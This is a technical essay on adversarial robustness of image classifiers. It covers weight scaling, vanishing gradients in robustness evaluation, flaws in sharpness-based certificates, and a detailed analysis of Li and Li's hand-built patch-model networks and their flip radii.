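Suppose a linear classifier has a margin of 3 on some input, and the worst perturbation within a budget of 8/255 lowers the margin by 4, to −1. The flip radius is then three quarters of the budget, or 6/255.

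| Weight scale γ | Clean loss | Loss after the attack | Flip radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.97 | 6/255 |
| 1 | 0.049 | 1.31 | 6/255 |
| 2 | 0.0025 | 2.13 | 6/255 |
| 5 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.01 | 6/255 |
| 10 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 10.00 | 6/255 |

Increasing γ rapidly lowers the clean loss but does not make the classifier more robust. If every attacked input is misclassified, as this one is, the average adversarial loss is lowest at γ = 0, where the classifier guesses and the loss is log 2. Scaling up a fragile classifier therefore doesn't help adversarial training, which can reduce the loss much below log 2 only by changing the direction of the weights.

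When a perturbation is too small to cross the boundary, larger weights can reduce how much it raises the loss. A perturbation that lowers the margin from 3 to 2 raises the loss by 0.078 at γ = 1 but by only 0.00005 at γ = 5. In *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025) observed this effect after training a ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 and multiplying its last-layer weights by factors from 0.25 to 50 without retraining. They applied an ℓ2 attack with a total length of at most 0.025, a twentieth of the usual ℓ2 budget, and 90.33 per cent of test images were still classified correctly. At large factors, the attack barely raised the loss on most images. On one example image at a factor of 50, the loss stayed almost constant for most of the attack and then rose sharply.

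The width of this flat region varied from image to image, and Walter and colleagues found it too small to prevent label flips. When they followed a standard ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 8/255, the curvature of the loss peaked near the decision boundary and then dropped almost to zero on the far side, where the network was confident in the wrong class. A flat loss around an input thus indicates that the network is confident there, whether or not it is correct.

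### Attacks that stall on large scores

Large weights can also make a fragile network look robust in tests. Projected gradient descent usually follows the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, and for two classes that gradient equals the gradient of the output margin at γ = 1 multiplied by

−γ / (1 + e^(γm)),

where m is that margin. With m = 3, the size of this factor is 0.047 at γ = 1 and 0.0000015 at γ = 5. At γ = 40 it is about 3 × 10⁻⁵¹, which is too small for the single-precision numbers that most networks use, and the computer rounds it to zero.

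Croce and Hein (2020) explain in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* that an ℓ∞ attack has no direction to follow when the computer rounds a tiny gradient to zero. The attack moves each pixel by the sign of the gradient, which would be correct in exact arithmetic but is lost in the rounding.

Croce and Hein's main example is a CIFAR-10 network, published by Atzmon and colleagues in 2019, that labels 81.30 per cent of clean images correctly. When they attacked it with their improved version of projected gradient descent, using the cross-entropy loss and a budget of 0.031, accuracy fell only to 79.67 per cent, so the network seemed almost immune. Under the full AutoAttack suite, accuracy fell to 40.22 per cent. They also ran ordinary projected gradient descent on 1,000 test images after dividing the network's scores by 10, 100 or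 1,000. With the original scores, almost every entry of the gradient was zero, and dividing the scores was enough to give a much more accurate estimate of robustness.

Dividing all the scores by a constant cannot change the true robust accuracy. If the measured robust accuracy drops after the division, the earlier measurement was too high.

Another remedy is to replace the loss. According to *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack* (2022), Carlini and Wagner noticed the vanishing gradient in 2017 and tried several substitutes for cross-entropy. One is the highest score among the wrong classes minus the score of the correct class, which contains no exponentials. On Atzmon and colleagues' network, ordinary projected gradient descent with cross-entropy left 78.94 per cent accuracy at every step size Croce and Hein used. With the difference of scores,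 the same attack found many more adversarial examples and left between 40.3 and 42.3 per cent.

The difference of scores still changes with γ, so an extreme scale could in principle cause trouble there too. Croce and Hein therefore proposed the difference of logits ratio, or DLR ("logits" is another word for class scores):

DLR = −(z_y − highest wrong score) / (highest score − third-highest score),

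where z_y is the score of the correct class. The scale cancels in the division. If the correct class scores 9 and the next two classes score 6 and 3, the DLR is −3/6, or −0.5, and it is still −0.5 if all three scores are fifty times larger. It becomes positive only when the network misclassifies the input.

Croce and Hein compared their attacks on 49 networks without random components. The cross-entropy version did much worse than the best attack on some of them, trailing it by 89 percentage points in the worst case. The DLR version, aimed at each of nine wrong classes in turn, was never more than 12 points behind. Score scale may not explain all of these failures, since some defences hide gradients in other ways. Croce and Hein explicitly attribute only the failure on Atzmon and colleagues' network to score scale. On that network, the cross-entropy attack gave a robust accuracy nearly twice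 the true figure.

### Certificates that change with the weights

A certificate is supposed to avoid such errors, because it rests on a proof instead of a search. But a certificate can itself depend on how large the weights are, or even on how the network stores them. Walter and colleagues derived one that limits how much an ℓ2 perturbation of a given length can raise the loss. It uses a measure of curvature called relative sharpness, the product of three quantities:

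- the squared length of the last layer's weights;
- the squared length of the feature vector that the layer receives;
- the sum of p_j(1 − p_j) over the classes, which is close to zero when the network is confident.

Lower sharpness gives a larger certified radius, up to a fixed limit. Scaling the weights by γ multiplies their squared length by γ², but the confidence term shrinks exponentially. For the two-class input with a margin of 3, their product falls from 0.09 at γ = 1 to 0.000015 at γ = 5. The certified radius therefore grows, while the flip radius stays the same. These results are compatible because the certificate concerns rises in the loss, not flips. Walter and colleagues also say they did not intend it as a tight practical guarantee.

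Opazo found two more serious problems. The simpler one is that sharpness can change while the network's outputs stay the same. Adding the same vector to every class's weights raises all the scores equally, which the softmax cancels, but it can make the squared length of the weights arbitrarily large. Even the common practice of setting one class's weights to zero doubles the measure on average, compared with weights that add up to zero across classes. The effect may often be modest, because in five ResNets whose weights Opazo did not alter, the excess started at 10 to 12 per cent and weight decay drove it towards zero during training.

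The other problem makes the certificate invalid. Its proof assumes that the gradient of the loss is zero at each training input, which would hold if the weights minimised the loss on that input. But cross-entropy on a single input has no minimum at finite weights, and at a minimum of the average loss the individual gradients only cancel one another. Opazo shows that, with the three conflicting labels described earlier, changing the input from 1 to 0.99 raises the loss on a majority-label copy by 0.00232, more than 210 times the rise of 0.000011 that the certificate allows.

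The omitted gradient also matters in trained networks. Opazo perturbed the last-layer features of five CIFAR-10 networks on 2,048 test images. With a permitted loss increase of 0.10, a radius computed from sharpness alone failed for 24.43 per cent of the 10,240 network-image pairs. This is not a failure rate for attacks on images, because the perturbations changed features rather than pixels.

Opazo's corrected bound keeps the gradient. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the features, and D is the largest distance between the weight vectors of any two classes, a feature change of length r raises the loss by at most

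‖g‖₂ r + D² r² / 8.

Scaling the weights changes g and D, but adding a common vector to every class's weights does not. If two classes have D = 1 and a margin of 3 at γ = 1, the true distance to the boundary in feature space is 3. The prediction is safe as long as the loss stays below log 2, so the bound certifies a distance of 2.8 at γ = 0.5, 2.1 at γ = 1 and 0.47 at γ = 5. All three certificates are valid, but they get looser as the weights grow. Since the scale does not affect the predictions, a user can shrink the scores first and certify the rescaled network.

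### What limits the scale in practice

In practice, weights stay finite partly because training stops. If only the scale changes during training, γ in the two-class example grows at a rate of 3/(1 + e^(3γ)), which soon becomes very small. Every tenfold increase in training time then adds only about 0.77 to γ. Early stopping, which ends training when performance on held-out data stops improving, limits this growth further.

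Weight decay adds a penalty, usually λ/2 times the squared length of the weights, so the training objective reaches its minimum at a finite scale. If the weights in the example have length 1 at γ = 1, the best scale is about 1.7 for λ = 0.01 and about 3.1 for λ = 0.0001. Reducing λ a hundredfold less than doubles the best scale because the clean loss falls exponentially as the scale grows.

Label smoothing lowers the target probability for the correct class from 1 to, say, 0.95 and gives the other class 0.05. The loss is then lowest at a margin of log(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9, and any further growth in the margin raises it. Opazo's conflicting labels worked the same way, with a best probability of two thirds.

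*Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (2021) found that weight decay, weight clipping and early stopping all improved the robustness of adversarially trained networks. Shrinking the weights of a homogeneous network cannot by itself make it more robust, so these methods probably help because they also change the direction of the weights, and therefore the mixture of features that the network uses.

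## Two networks built by hand, one on each kind of feature

Li and Li set the weights of two small networks by hand, the first along non-robust features and the second along robust ones. Scaling up either network brings its clean loss close to zero on the same data. Li and Li report that an attacker can then make the first network misclassify almost every input, but the second almost none.

### The patch model

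An input X in Li and Li's artificial data consists of P patches x_1, …, x_P, each a list of d numbers. Each of the k classes has a robust feature u_j and a non-robust feature v_j. Each feature is a direction in the space of a single patch, written as a list with a 1 in one position and zeros everywhere else. No two features share a position, so d must be at least 2k, and they assume it is much larger.

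To generate an input, first draw a label y, with all k classes equally likely, and divide the patches at random into robust and non-robust ones. Patch p is then

- α_p u_y + ξ_p if it is a robust patch,
- β_p v_y + ξ_p if it is a non-robust patch.

The strengths α_p and β_p are random positive numbers that stay close to their averages. The noise ξ_p is a list of d independent normal variables with mean 0 and standard deviation σ_n.

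The robust features are strong but sparse, and the non-robust ones are weak but dense. Li and Li compare the robust patches to the few places in a photograph that show a cat's ears or an elephant's trunk, and the non-robust patches to the rest, where faint textures look like random noise to a person. Formally, every α_p is much larger than every β_p, and for some power τ, the sum of α_p^τ over the robust patches is much smaller than the sum of β_p^τ over the non-robust ones. With τ = 0, the second condition only compares the numbers of patches. It is far more demanding with τ ≥ 3, which Li and Li assume in their analysis of training. A single robust patch ten times as strong as the non-robust ones would then require well over 1,000 non-robust patches. Neither proof about the hand-built networks uses this condition.

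In the proofs, σ_n is 1/√d, while α, β and the perturbation budget ε stay fixed as d grows. With d = 10,000 and β = 1, each noise entry is typically about 0.01, but together the 10,000 entries give the noise in a patch an ℓ2 length of about 1, the same as the signal. Someone looking at the whole patch would find the signal hard to see, but a network that uses only the coordinate of v_y gets a signal of 1 against noise of about 0.01.

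The patch structure comes from *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020), which used it to explain why averaging several networks improves accuracy. (Yuanzhi Li is an author of both papers.) In that paper, each class has two equally important features, much as a car can be recognised by its wheels or its headlights. An input can also contain features of other classes. For example, a car's headlight may look like a cat's eye. Li and Li leave out this overlap. In their data, noise aside, either kind of feature identifies the class by itself. A classifier can therefore be robust without losing clean accuracy, unlike in the model of Tsipras and colleagues, where the only robust feature is wrong 5 per cent of the time.

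### The two networks

Li and Li's network has m filters for each class, where a filter is a list of d weights. It applies every filter to every patch, passes the results through the smoothed ReLU and adds them up:

F_i(X) = the sum of ReLU(w_(i,r)·x_p) over all filters r of class i and all patches p.

There are no biases, and the second layer only adds, so the filters are the only weights. The hand-built networks use m = 1. For class i, the v-network has the filter γv_i and the u-network has the filter γu_i, where γ is the weight scale. To score class i, the v-network takes each patch's coordinate along v_i, multiplies it by γ, drops the negative values and adds up the rest.

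The smoothing matters little here. For positive z, the smoothed ReLU lies between z − 2ϱ/3 and z, where ϱ is its small threshold. It can therefore lower a score by at most 2Pϱ/3 compared with a plain ReLU, and this bound does not grow with γ.

### Four patches without noise

Take two classes, four patches, no noise and a plain ReLU. Let each patch have four coordinates, in the order u_1, u_2, v_1, v_2. An input of class 1 has one robust patch of strength 10 and three non-robust patches of strength 1:

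- the robust patch is (10, 0, 0, 0);
- each non-robust patch is (0, 0, 1, 0).

The v-network adds up the third coordinates for class 1 and the fourth for class 2, so class 1 wins by 3γ to 0.

Now let the budget be 1.2. The attacker does not change the robust patch and adds (0, 0, −1, 1.2) to each of the other three, which turns them into (0, 0, 0, 1.2). In an unperturbed input of class 2, those patches would be (0, 0, 0, 1), so the attacked patches carry the class 2 feature more strongly than real ones do. Ten of the sixteen coordinates are unchanged. The v-network's score is now 0 for class 1 and 3.6γ for class 2.

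The u-network adds up the first coordinates for class 1 and the second coordinates for class 2. On the clean input it scores 10γ to 0. The attack on the v-network does not affect these scores, because it changes only the third and fourth coordinates. An attacker who knows the u-network can lower the 10 to 8.8 and set the second coordinate to 1.2 in all four patches. Lowering the first coordinate of the non-robust patches has no effect, because it is already zero and the ReLU drops negative values. The worst possible result is therefore 8.8γ to 4.8γ, and the prediction stays correct.

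| | Score of class 1 | Score of class 2 | Loss at γ = 1 | Loss at γ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v-network, clean input | 3γ | 0 | 0.049 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| v-network, attacked | 0 | 3.6γ | 3.63 | 18.0 |
| u-network, clean input | 10γ | 0 | 0.00005 | 2 × 10⁻²² |
| u-network, worst case | 8.8γ | 4.8γ | 0.018 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |

At γ = 5, both clean losses are so small that the networks would be hard to distinguish by testing them on clean data. The attack on the v-network succeeds at every positive γ, so the scaling is needed only to make the loss small.

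### Proposition 3.1

Li and Li's Proposition 3.1 extends the first half of the example to any number of classes and to noisy inputs. For the v-network, as γ goes to infinity,

- the clean loss on the training set tends to o(1);
- the probability that a new input has an adversarial example within the budget ε tends to 1 − o(1).

Here o(1) is a quantity that shrinks to zero as d grows. The proof compares the scores before and after one particular perturbation. Let n be the number of non-robust patches, B the sum of their strengths β_p, and s the size of the largest noise entry at the coordinate of any v_j in any patch.

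In a non-robust patch, the filter for the correct class returns γ times β_p plus one noise entry, which is at least γ(β_p − s). In a robust patch it returns only noise, because v_y and u_y are orthogonal. Added up over the patches, and allowing for the smoothing, this gives

F_y(X) ≥ γ(B − ns) − 2nϱ/3.

A wrong class j has a filter orthogonal to both u_y and v_y, so it picks up nothing but noise in any patch:

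F_j(X) ≤ γPs.

The output margin is therefore at least γ(B − 2Ps) − 2Pϱ/3. If the noise is small enough that B exceeds 2Ps, the margin grows without limit as γ increases, so the loss on that input goes to zero.

For the attack, pick any wrong class y′. Leave the robust patches alone and add to each non-robust patch p the perturbation

δ_p = −β_p v_y + ε v_y′.

Li and Li illustrate this with a grid of nine patches, in which the attacker changes the six non-robust ones. Because v_y and v_y′ lie on different axes, δ_p lowers one coordinate by β_p, raises another by ε, and leaves the rest unchanged. The ℓ∞ norm of the perturbation is therefore the largest of ε and the β_p, which is ε as long as no β_p exceeds ε.

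Each non-robust patch has now become ε v_y′ + ξ_p. The filter for y′ returns at least γ(ε − s) there, and hence

F_y′(X + Δ) ≥ γn(ε − s) − 2nϱ/3,

where Δ is the whole perturbation. Every other class, including the correct one, is left with noise and scores at most γPs. The class y′ wins if γ is large and nε exceeds 2Ps, which completes the proof.

The attacker needs to know the label, which patches are non-robust and how strong each one is, but not the noise, the weight scale or any gradient. Any wrong class can serve as y′. Li and Li choose one at random, and the network then predicts it.

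The size of s depends on the number of noise entries. By a standard bound that Li and Li quote, the largest of N independent normal variables with standard deviation σ_n exceeds σ_n(√(2 log 2N) + t) with probability at most e^(−t²/2)/2. Ten classes and sixteen patches give 160 entries, so for d = 10,000 and t = 3, s stays below 0.064 in more than 99 per cent of inputs. If fifteen of the sixteen patches are non-robust with β = 1, then B is 15 and 2Ps is at most about 2.

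(Li and Li write the noise bound as a constant times σ_n, without the logarithm. No fixed constant would hold with a probability approaching one, since a normal variable exceeds any fixed multiple of its standard deviation with some fixed probability. The slip is harmless, because σ_n shrinks much faster than the logarithm grows.)

### What "o(1)" and "with high probability" promise

Two limits are at work in the proposition. First γ goes to infinity while d stays fixed, and then d grows.

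For a given training set, the clean loss tends to zero if the v-network classifies every input correctly, and grows without limit if it misclassifies even one. The o(1) in the first part of the proposition is therefore best understood as a probability. The clean loss tends to zero except on training sets with a misclassified input, which become rarer as d grows.

In the second part, o(1) is the probability that noise saves an input from the attack. Without noise, the attack always works.

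In the paper, "with high probability" means with probability at least 1 − e^(−Ω(log² d)). Here Ω(log² d) stands for a quantity that is at least c·log² d for some positive constant c, which the paper does not specify. The chance of failure is then at most d^(−c·log d), which eventually falls below any fixed power of 1/d as d grows. The training set contains poly(d) inputs, meaning that its size grows no faster than some fixed power of d, so the chance of failure on one input multiplied by the number of inputs still goes to zero. A property that holds with high probability for one input therefore also holds with high probability for all the training inputs at once. A probability of 1 − o(1) for each input would not be enough, because if each input failed with probability 1/d, a training set of d² inputs would contain about d failures.

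Neither phrase gives a number for a particular d. When d = 100, the chance of failure e^(−c·log² d) is six in ten billion if c is 1, but 12 per cent if c is 0.1. Learning something about a network of a given size requires the inequalities with s.

### Proposition 3.2

Proposition 3.2 shows that the u-network, unlike the v-network, is robust. As γ goes to infinity, its clean loss and the probability that a new input has an adversarial example within the budget both tend to o(1). The proof has to cover every perturbation Δ whose entries are at most ε in absolute value, whereas the proof for the v-network needed only one successful perturbation.

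Li and Li bound the two scores separately. In a robust patch, the coordinate of u_y holds α_p plus noise, and the attacker can lower it by at most ε. The non-robust patches cannot make the score smaller, because the ReLU never returns a negative number. So the correct class scores at least about

γ × (the sum of α_p − ε − noise over the robust patches).

For a wrong class j, the coordinate of u_j holds only noise on the clean input, and the attacker can raise it by at most ε in each of the P patches. Its score is at most

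Pγ(ε + noise).

Li and Li then say that the first score is larger because the sum of the α_p is much greater than ε plus the noise. The same inequalities with Δ = 0 show that the clean loss vanishes.

The last step omits the factor P because Li and Li treat the number of patches as a constant when they compare the scores. The argument needs the sum of strengths to be well above Pε, not just above ε. The four-patch example meets this condition comfortably, with 8.8γ against 4.8γ.

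The notation obscures a related gap. By the paper's definition, "α ≫ ε" means that α/ε grows without limit as d grows, but in the appendix, both α and ε stay between fixed constants. Both cannot hold, so in this proof "≫" can only mean "several times larger", by a factor that depends on P. Proposition 3.1 does not have this problem because its proof compares β and ε with σ_n, which does go to zero.

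### What each assumption does

The attack on the v-network changes one coordinate by β_p, so it stays within the budget only if β_p is at most ε. In the main text, Li and Li state only that β and ε are of the same order of magnitude, which would allow β to be ten times ε, but in the appendix they add the condition that ε is larger than β. At a budget of 0.2, the attacker in the four-patch example can lower the correct class only to 2.4γ and raise the other class to at most 0.8γ, so the v-network is robust at that budget. The condition is stricter than necessary, though, because an attacker can flip a prediction without fully erasing the feature. At a budget of 0.9, the correct class keeps 0.3γ, far less than the 2.7γ that the attacker can write into the same three patches for the other class.

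The assumption that every feature lies on a coordinate axis matters most in Proposition 3.2. Allen-Zhu and Li require only that features are orthogonal and have length 1. If u_1 were spread evenly over 100 coordinates, a robust patch of strength 10 would have entries of size 1, and a perturbation with a budget of 1.2 could erase them. The u-network would do as well as before on clean data but no longer be robust.

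Spreading features over several coordinates does not protect the v-network either, although the perturbation in the proof may then exceed the budget. If v_1 and v_2 share two coordinates, as (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, then removing 1 unit of v_1 and adding 1.2 units of v_2 changes the second coordinate by 1.56. The attacker can instead lower only the second coordinate by 1.2. This leaves 0.15 units of v_1 in the patch and adds 0.85 units of v_2, which is enough to flip the prediction.

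Proposition 3.1 also depends on the network using only v. According to Li and Li, the filters of a trained network are roughly a mixture, A·u_i + B·v_i, plus noise. In the four-patch example, such a network scores the correct class 10A + 3B and the other class 0 on the clean input. The perturbation from the proof changes these scores to 10A and 3.6B, so the attack fails if A is more than 0.36 times B. An attacker who knows the weights can do better by moving the u and v coordinates together in all four patches, which lowers the correct class to 8.8A − 1.2B and raises the other to 4.8A + 4.8B. The network withstands this only if A is more than 1.5 times B. To be robust in this example, the network must therefore weight the robust feature more heavily than the non-robust one, and not merely learn it. This fits Li and Li's remark that a robust network has to learn "primarily" the robust feature.

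The noise must be small mainly so that the clean loss can approach zero. Suppose every entry in the four-patch example has noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the value Li and Li use in a simulation. The v-network's margin then averages 2.88γ with a standard deviation of 0.22γ, and the network almost never misclassifies a clean input. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, as large as β, the margin averages about 2.1γ with a standard deviation of 2.0γ. The network then misclassifies about 15 per cent of clean inputs, so scaling the network up cannot bring the clean loss to zero.

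## How large a perturbation each hand-built network withstands

In the four-patch example, a budget of 1.2 flips the v-network's prediction but not the u-network's, and a budget of 0.2 flips neither. Each network's exact flip radius is easy to calculate because every feature has its own coordinate, which the attacker can change separately. With the numbers from Li and Li's simulation, the network built on robust features is the more fragile of the two.

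### The flip radii

We assume a plain ReLU, no noise and no biases. Of the P patches, R are robust with strength α, and the other N are non-robust with strength β. On a clean input, the u-network gives the correct class a score of γRα and every other class a score of 0.

An attacker can lower the coordinate of u_y by ε in each robust patch, which leaves α − ε there. As in the four-patch example, lowering it in the other patches has no effect. The attacker can also pick a wrong class j and raise the coordinate of u_j by ε in all P patches, whether or not they held a robust feature before. No other change affects these two scores, so the worst case for a budget of up to α is

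- γR(α − ε) for the correct class,
- γPε for the wrong class.

The scores are equal when ε = Rα/(P + R), which is the flip radius. The same reasoning applies to the v-network, with N in place of R and β in place of α:

- u-network: Rα / (P + R)
- v-network: Nβ / (P + N)

The weight scale γ multiplies both scores, so it cancels. In the four-patch example, the radii are 10/5 = 2.0 for the u-network and 3/7 ≈ 0.43 for the v-network.

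The v-network's radius is always below β/2 because N is at most P. The attack in the proof of Proposition 3.1 uses a budget of β, so it is more than twice as large as necessary.

The u-network's radius has no such relation to α. If the number of robust patches stays fixed while the total grows, the radius shrinks towards zero. This happens because the network sums the u-coordinates of all P patches, although only R of them carry signal, and each of the others gives the attacker another place to add ε to the wrong class.

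### The numbers in the simulation

Li and Li test their theory on artificial data with two classes and sixteen patches. One patch is robust, with strength 2, and fifteen are non-robust, with strength 1. The formulas give a flip radius of 2/17, or about 0.12, for the u-network and 15/31, or about 0.48, for the v-network.

A perturbation budget of 0.2 is enough to fool the u-network but not the v-network. Against the u-network, the attacker lowers the robust patch from 2 to 1.8 and adds 0.2 to the wrong class's u-coordinate in sixteen patches, so the wrong class scores 3.2γ and the correct class 1.8γ. Against the v-network, the same budget leaves the correct class with 15 × 0.8γ = 12γ and gives the wrong class only 3.2γ.

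Mixing the two features does not help here. Filters γ(u_i + v_i), which weight both equally, give a radius of 0.27. The simulated data contain noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, which hardly changes the u-network's average radius and typically moves a single input's radius by only about 0.02.

The smoothing of the ReLU matters more when the weights are small. In its cubic part, the smoothed ReLU shrinks small inputs much more than large ones, so sixteen faint entries count for less against one strong one. The simulation uses a smoothing threshold ϱ of 1, for which the noiseless radii are:

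| Weight scale γ | u-network | v-network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| Plain ReLU, any γ | 0.12 | 0.48 |

At γ = 1 the u-network is slightly more robust than the v-network, but by γ = 2 the order has reversed. Propositions 3.1 and 3.2 concern the limit γ → ∞, where the smoothing has no effect. None of the radii in the table is close to the perturbation budget of 1.2 that Li and Li use in the simulation.

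### Why dense non-robust features make the u-network fragile

The u-network fails whenever two of Li and Li's assumptions both hold, not just with the simulation's numbers. The assumptions are that the non-robust features are denser than the robust ones, in the sense that Rα³ is much smaller than Nβ³, and that the budget ε is larger than β.

Since α is larger than β, Rα³ is larger than Rαβ². If Rα³ is smaller than Nβ³, then Rα must be smaller than Nβ. The u-network's flip radius therefore satisfies

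Rα / (P + R) < Nβ / (P + R) < β < ε.

The middle step holds because N is smaller than P + R. The argument works as long as Rα³ is smaller than Nβ³, even if only slightly.

This conclusion also holds for the smoothed ReLU at any weight scale. Multiplying a positive input by c > 1 multiplies the smoothed ReLU's output by at most c³. At a budget of β, a robust patch therefore adds at most (α/β)³ times as much to the correct class's score as each attacked patch adds to the wrong class's score. By the density condition, R robust patches add less in total than N attacked ones, and the attacker has P. The wrong class gets the higher score, so the flip radius is still below β.

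With a plain ReLU, the density condition makes the u-network more fragile than the v-network in every case. The condition implies that α is smaller than β times the cube root of N/R, so the u-network's radius is below β/3. It also implies that N is larger than R, so the v-network's radius is above β/3.

The gap between the two networks' flip radii widens as the data fit the assumptions better. Suppose α = 5 and β = 1, so the robust feature is five times as strong as the non-robust one, and one of the 501 patches is robust. Then Rα³ is 125 and Nβ³ is 500. The flip radius is 5/502, or about 0.01, for the u-network and about 0.50 for the v-network.

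The four-patch example avoids the problem because it meets the density condition only with τ = 0, where the condition just compares the numbers of patches, 1 and 3. With cubes, the numbers are 1,000 and 3, so the comparison goes in the wrong direction.

### Where the proof and the assumptions part ways

Proposition 3.2 states that the u-network is robust, but its proof treats P as a constant and drops it from the bound on a wrong class's score. That step is valid if α/ε grows without limit while P stays fixed, because Rα then eventually exceeds (P + R)ε. But on such data Rα³ is much larger than Nβ³, so the robust features are denser by Li and Li's measure.

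The density condition needs the opposite. Taken strictly, it requires the ratio Rα³/(Nβ³) to approach zero as d grows. With a fixed number of patches, N/R is at most P − 1, so this can't happen while α exceeds β. If P grows with d to make room for more non-robust patches, the factor P is no longer a constant that the proof can drop. If "much smaller" only means "several times smaller", as in the example with 501 patches, P is fixed but far too large to ignore.

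The appendix, where Li and Li prove that adversarial training leads to a robust network, has a similar omission. Their bound on a wrong class's score after the attack includes the response of that class's filters to the correct class's features, which is very small, but omits their response to a perturbation along the wrong class's own robust feature. By Li and Li's estimates, the weight on that feature is of order log d, as is the correct class's score. For a fixed perturbation budget, the missing term can therefore be as large as the correct class's score, which it has to stay below.

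One way to repair Proposition 3.2 is to restrict it to data with few patches. The u-network withstands a budget of ε if P is smaller than R(α/ε − 1). With one robust patch of strength 10 and a budget of 1.2, this allows up to seven patches. However, the density condition then no longer holds with cubes, and Li and Li need a condition of that kind to analyze training.

### A threshold in each neuron

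The other way is to change the network slightly. Li and Li's neurons have no biases, so they respond to any positive value, however small. Give each neuron a threshold b, so that the score of class i is

F_i(X) = γ × the sum of ReLU(u_i·x_p − b) over all patches p,

and choose b between ε and α − ε. After any perturbation within the budget, the coordinate of u_y in a robust patch is still at least α − ε, which is above the threshold, so the correct class has a positive score. The coordinate of a wrong class's feature is at most ε in every patch, which is below the threshold, so every wrong class scores exactly zero. The number of patches no longer matters, because entries below the threshold do not add up.

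Such a threshold exists whenever ε is smaller than α/2, and b = α/2 works for every such ε. With this threshold, the correct class leads by at least γR(α/2 − ε) after the attack. With a plain ReLU, scaling up the weights and thresholds together therefore brings both the clean loss and the loss on attacked inputs close to zero. The smoothed ReLU gives the same result because it is also zero for negative inputs and grows without limit for large positive ones. Noise reduces the guaranteed budget by the largest absolute noise value among the coordinates that hold robust features.

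The same change raises the v-network's flip radius to β/2, which is a much smaller gain.

| Setting | u, no threshold | u, threshold α/2 | v, no threshold | v, threshold β/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four patches, α = 10, β = 1 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 0.43 | 0.5 |
| Simulation: 16 patches, α = 2, β = 1 | 0.12 | 1.0 | 0.48 | 0.5 |
| 501 patches, α = 5, β = 1 | 0.01 | 2.5 | 0.50 | 0.5 |

With thresholds, the u-network is more robust in all three settings, as Li and Li's account of the two features would suggest. Replacing the sum of the patch responses with their maximum has the same effect, because the attacker must then make ε exceed α − ε in some patch, and perturbing the other patches does not help.

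Binghui Li (2025), in *Theoretical Understanding of Adversarial Examples*, also uses thresholds in a related problem, where each of two classes consists of several clusters of points. In his robust network, each cluster has its own neuron, whose bias term filters out noise and the signals of other clusters. That result concerns ℓ2 perturbations, but the thresholds serve the same purpose as in the patch model, where a network without them would add up many small disturbances.

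### The best any classifier can do

No classifier for the patch data can withstand a larger perturbation than the u-network with thresholds does. The entries of noiseless inputs all lie between 0 and α, so two such inputs from different classes differ by at most α in any entry. They differ by exactly α in at least one entry, because the robust feature of one input is absent from the other. The point halfway between them is therefore at an ℓ∞ distance of α/2 from both. An attacker with a budget of α/2 can turn either input into this point, and a classifier has to give the point a single label, so it misclassifies one of the two perturbed inputs.

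This is a general limit. As Kim, Moon and Yun (2025), in *The Cost of Robustness*, explain for ℓ2 perturbations, once the attacker's radius exceeds half the distance between two differently labelled points, the balls around them overlap and no function can be right on both. Below that limit, a robust classifier always exists in principle. Li gives a formula for two classes A and B:

f(x) = (d(x, B) − d(x, A)) / (d(x, B) + d(x, A)),

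where d(x, A) is the distance from x to the nearest point of class A. The sign of f shows which class is nearer, and a perturbation shorter than half the distance between the classes cannot change it.

A robust classifier may still require a large neural network. Li's general construction approximates f with a ReLU network whose number of parameters may grow exponentially with the input dimension. Kim and colleagues show that even fitting some sets of n points in d dimensions robustly requires a first hidden layer with at least min(n − 1, d) units, if the allowed ℓ∞ perturbation is more than half of the largest possible one. The patch data are much easier to classify robustly, because one filter and one threshold per class, applied to every patch, reach the limit of α/2.

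For the patch data, a stronger limit covers all k classes at once. Let M be the point whose entries all equal α/2. Every noiseless input lies within α/2 of M, whatever its class and wherever its robust patches are. An attacker with a budget of α/2 can therefore turn every noiseless input into M, and any label the classifier gives M is correct for only one of the k classes. If the inputs are noisy, the attacker can change only the signal, and the result is M plus noise, which still contains no information about the class. Robust accuracy is thus at most 1/k at any budget of α/2 or more.

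In the simulation α/2 is 1, but the perturbation budget is 1.2. With two classes, no classifier can then have a true robust accuracy above 50 per cent, which a classifier can also achieve by always predicting the same class. Measured accuracy may be higher because the attack may miss some adversarial examples and results vary by chance in a finite test sample. Elsewhere in the paper, Li and Li require the budget to be much smaller than the distance between classes, as it usually is for real images. In the simulation, the budget is 60 per cent of the distance between the noiseless classes, which is 2.

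Slightly different values would have satisfied all the conditions in their weaker form. With the same sixteen patches, β = 1, a robust strength α = 2.4 and a budget of 1.1, the budget is above β and below α/2 = 1.2. The density condition holds narrowly, since α³ is 13.8, which is less than Nβ³ = 15. A u-network with thresholds would be robust on these data before noise. More non-robust patches would allow a stronger robust feature.

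Adding thresholds cannot protect the v-network in the same way. Any classifier that uses only the coordinates of non-robust features receives noiseless entries between 0 and β, so the argument with M applies to it with β/2 in place of α/2. Its robust accuracy is at most 1/k at every budget of β/2 or more, and Li and Li assume a budget above β. Proposition 3.1 therefore reflects a limit of the non-robust features, however a network combines them, whereas Proposition 3.2 depends on having few patches or on adding thresholds that Li and Li's network lacks.

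## Why training for a large margin can still give fragile networks

With a suitable threshold in each neuron, a network can be as robust on the patch data as any classifier, but gradient descent would have to find those thresholds. A well-known theorem shows that once gradient descent has fitted the training data, the weights move towards a direction with a large normalised margin. This does not guarantee robustness, because an attacker changes the inputs rather than the weights, and the inputs can still be close to the decision boundary when the normalised margin is large.

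### Three margins in a linear classifier

Take the score 2x_1 + x_2 and the input (0.5, 0.25), which belongs to the positive class.

- The output margin is the score, 1.25.
- The normalised margin is 1.25/√5, or 0.559, at every weight scale.
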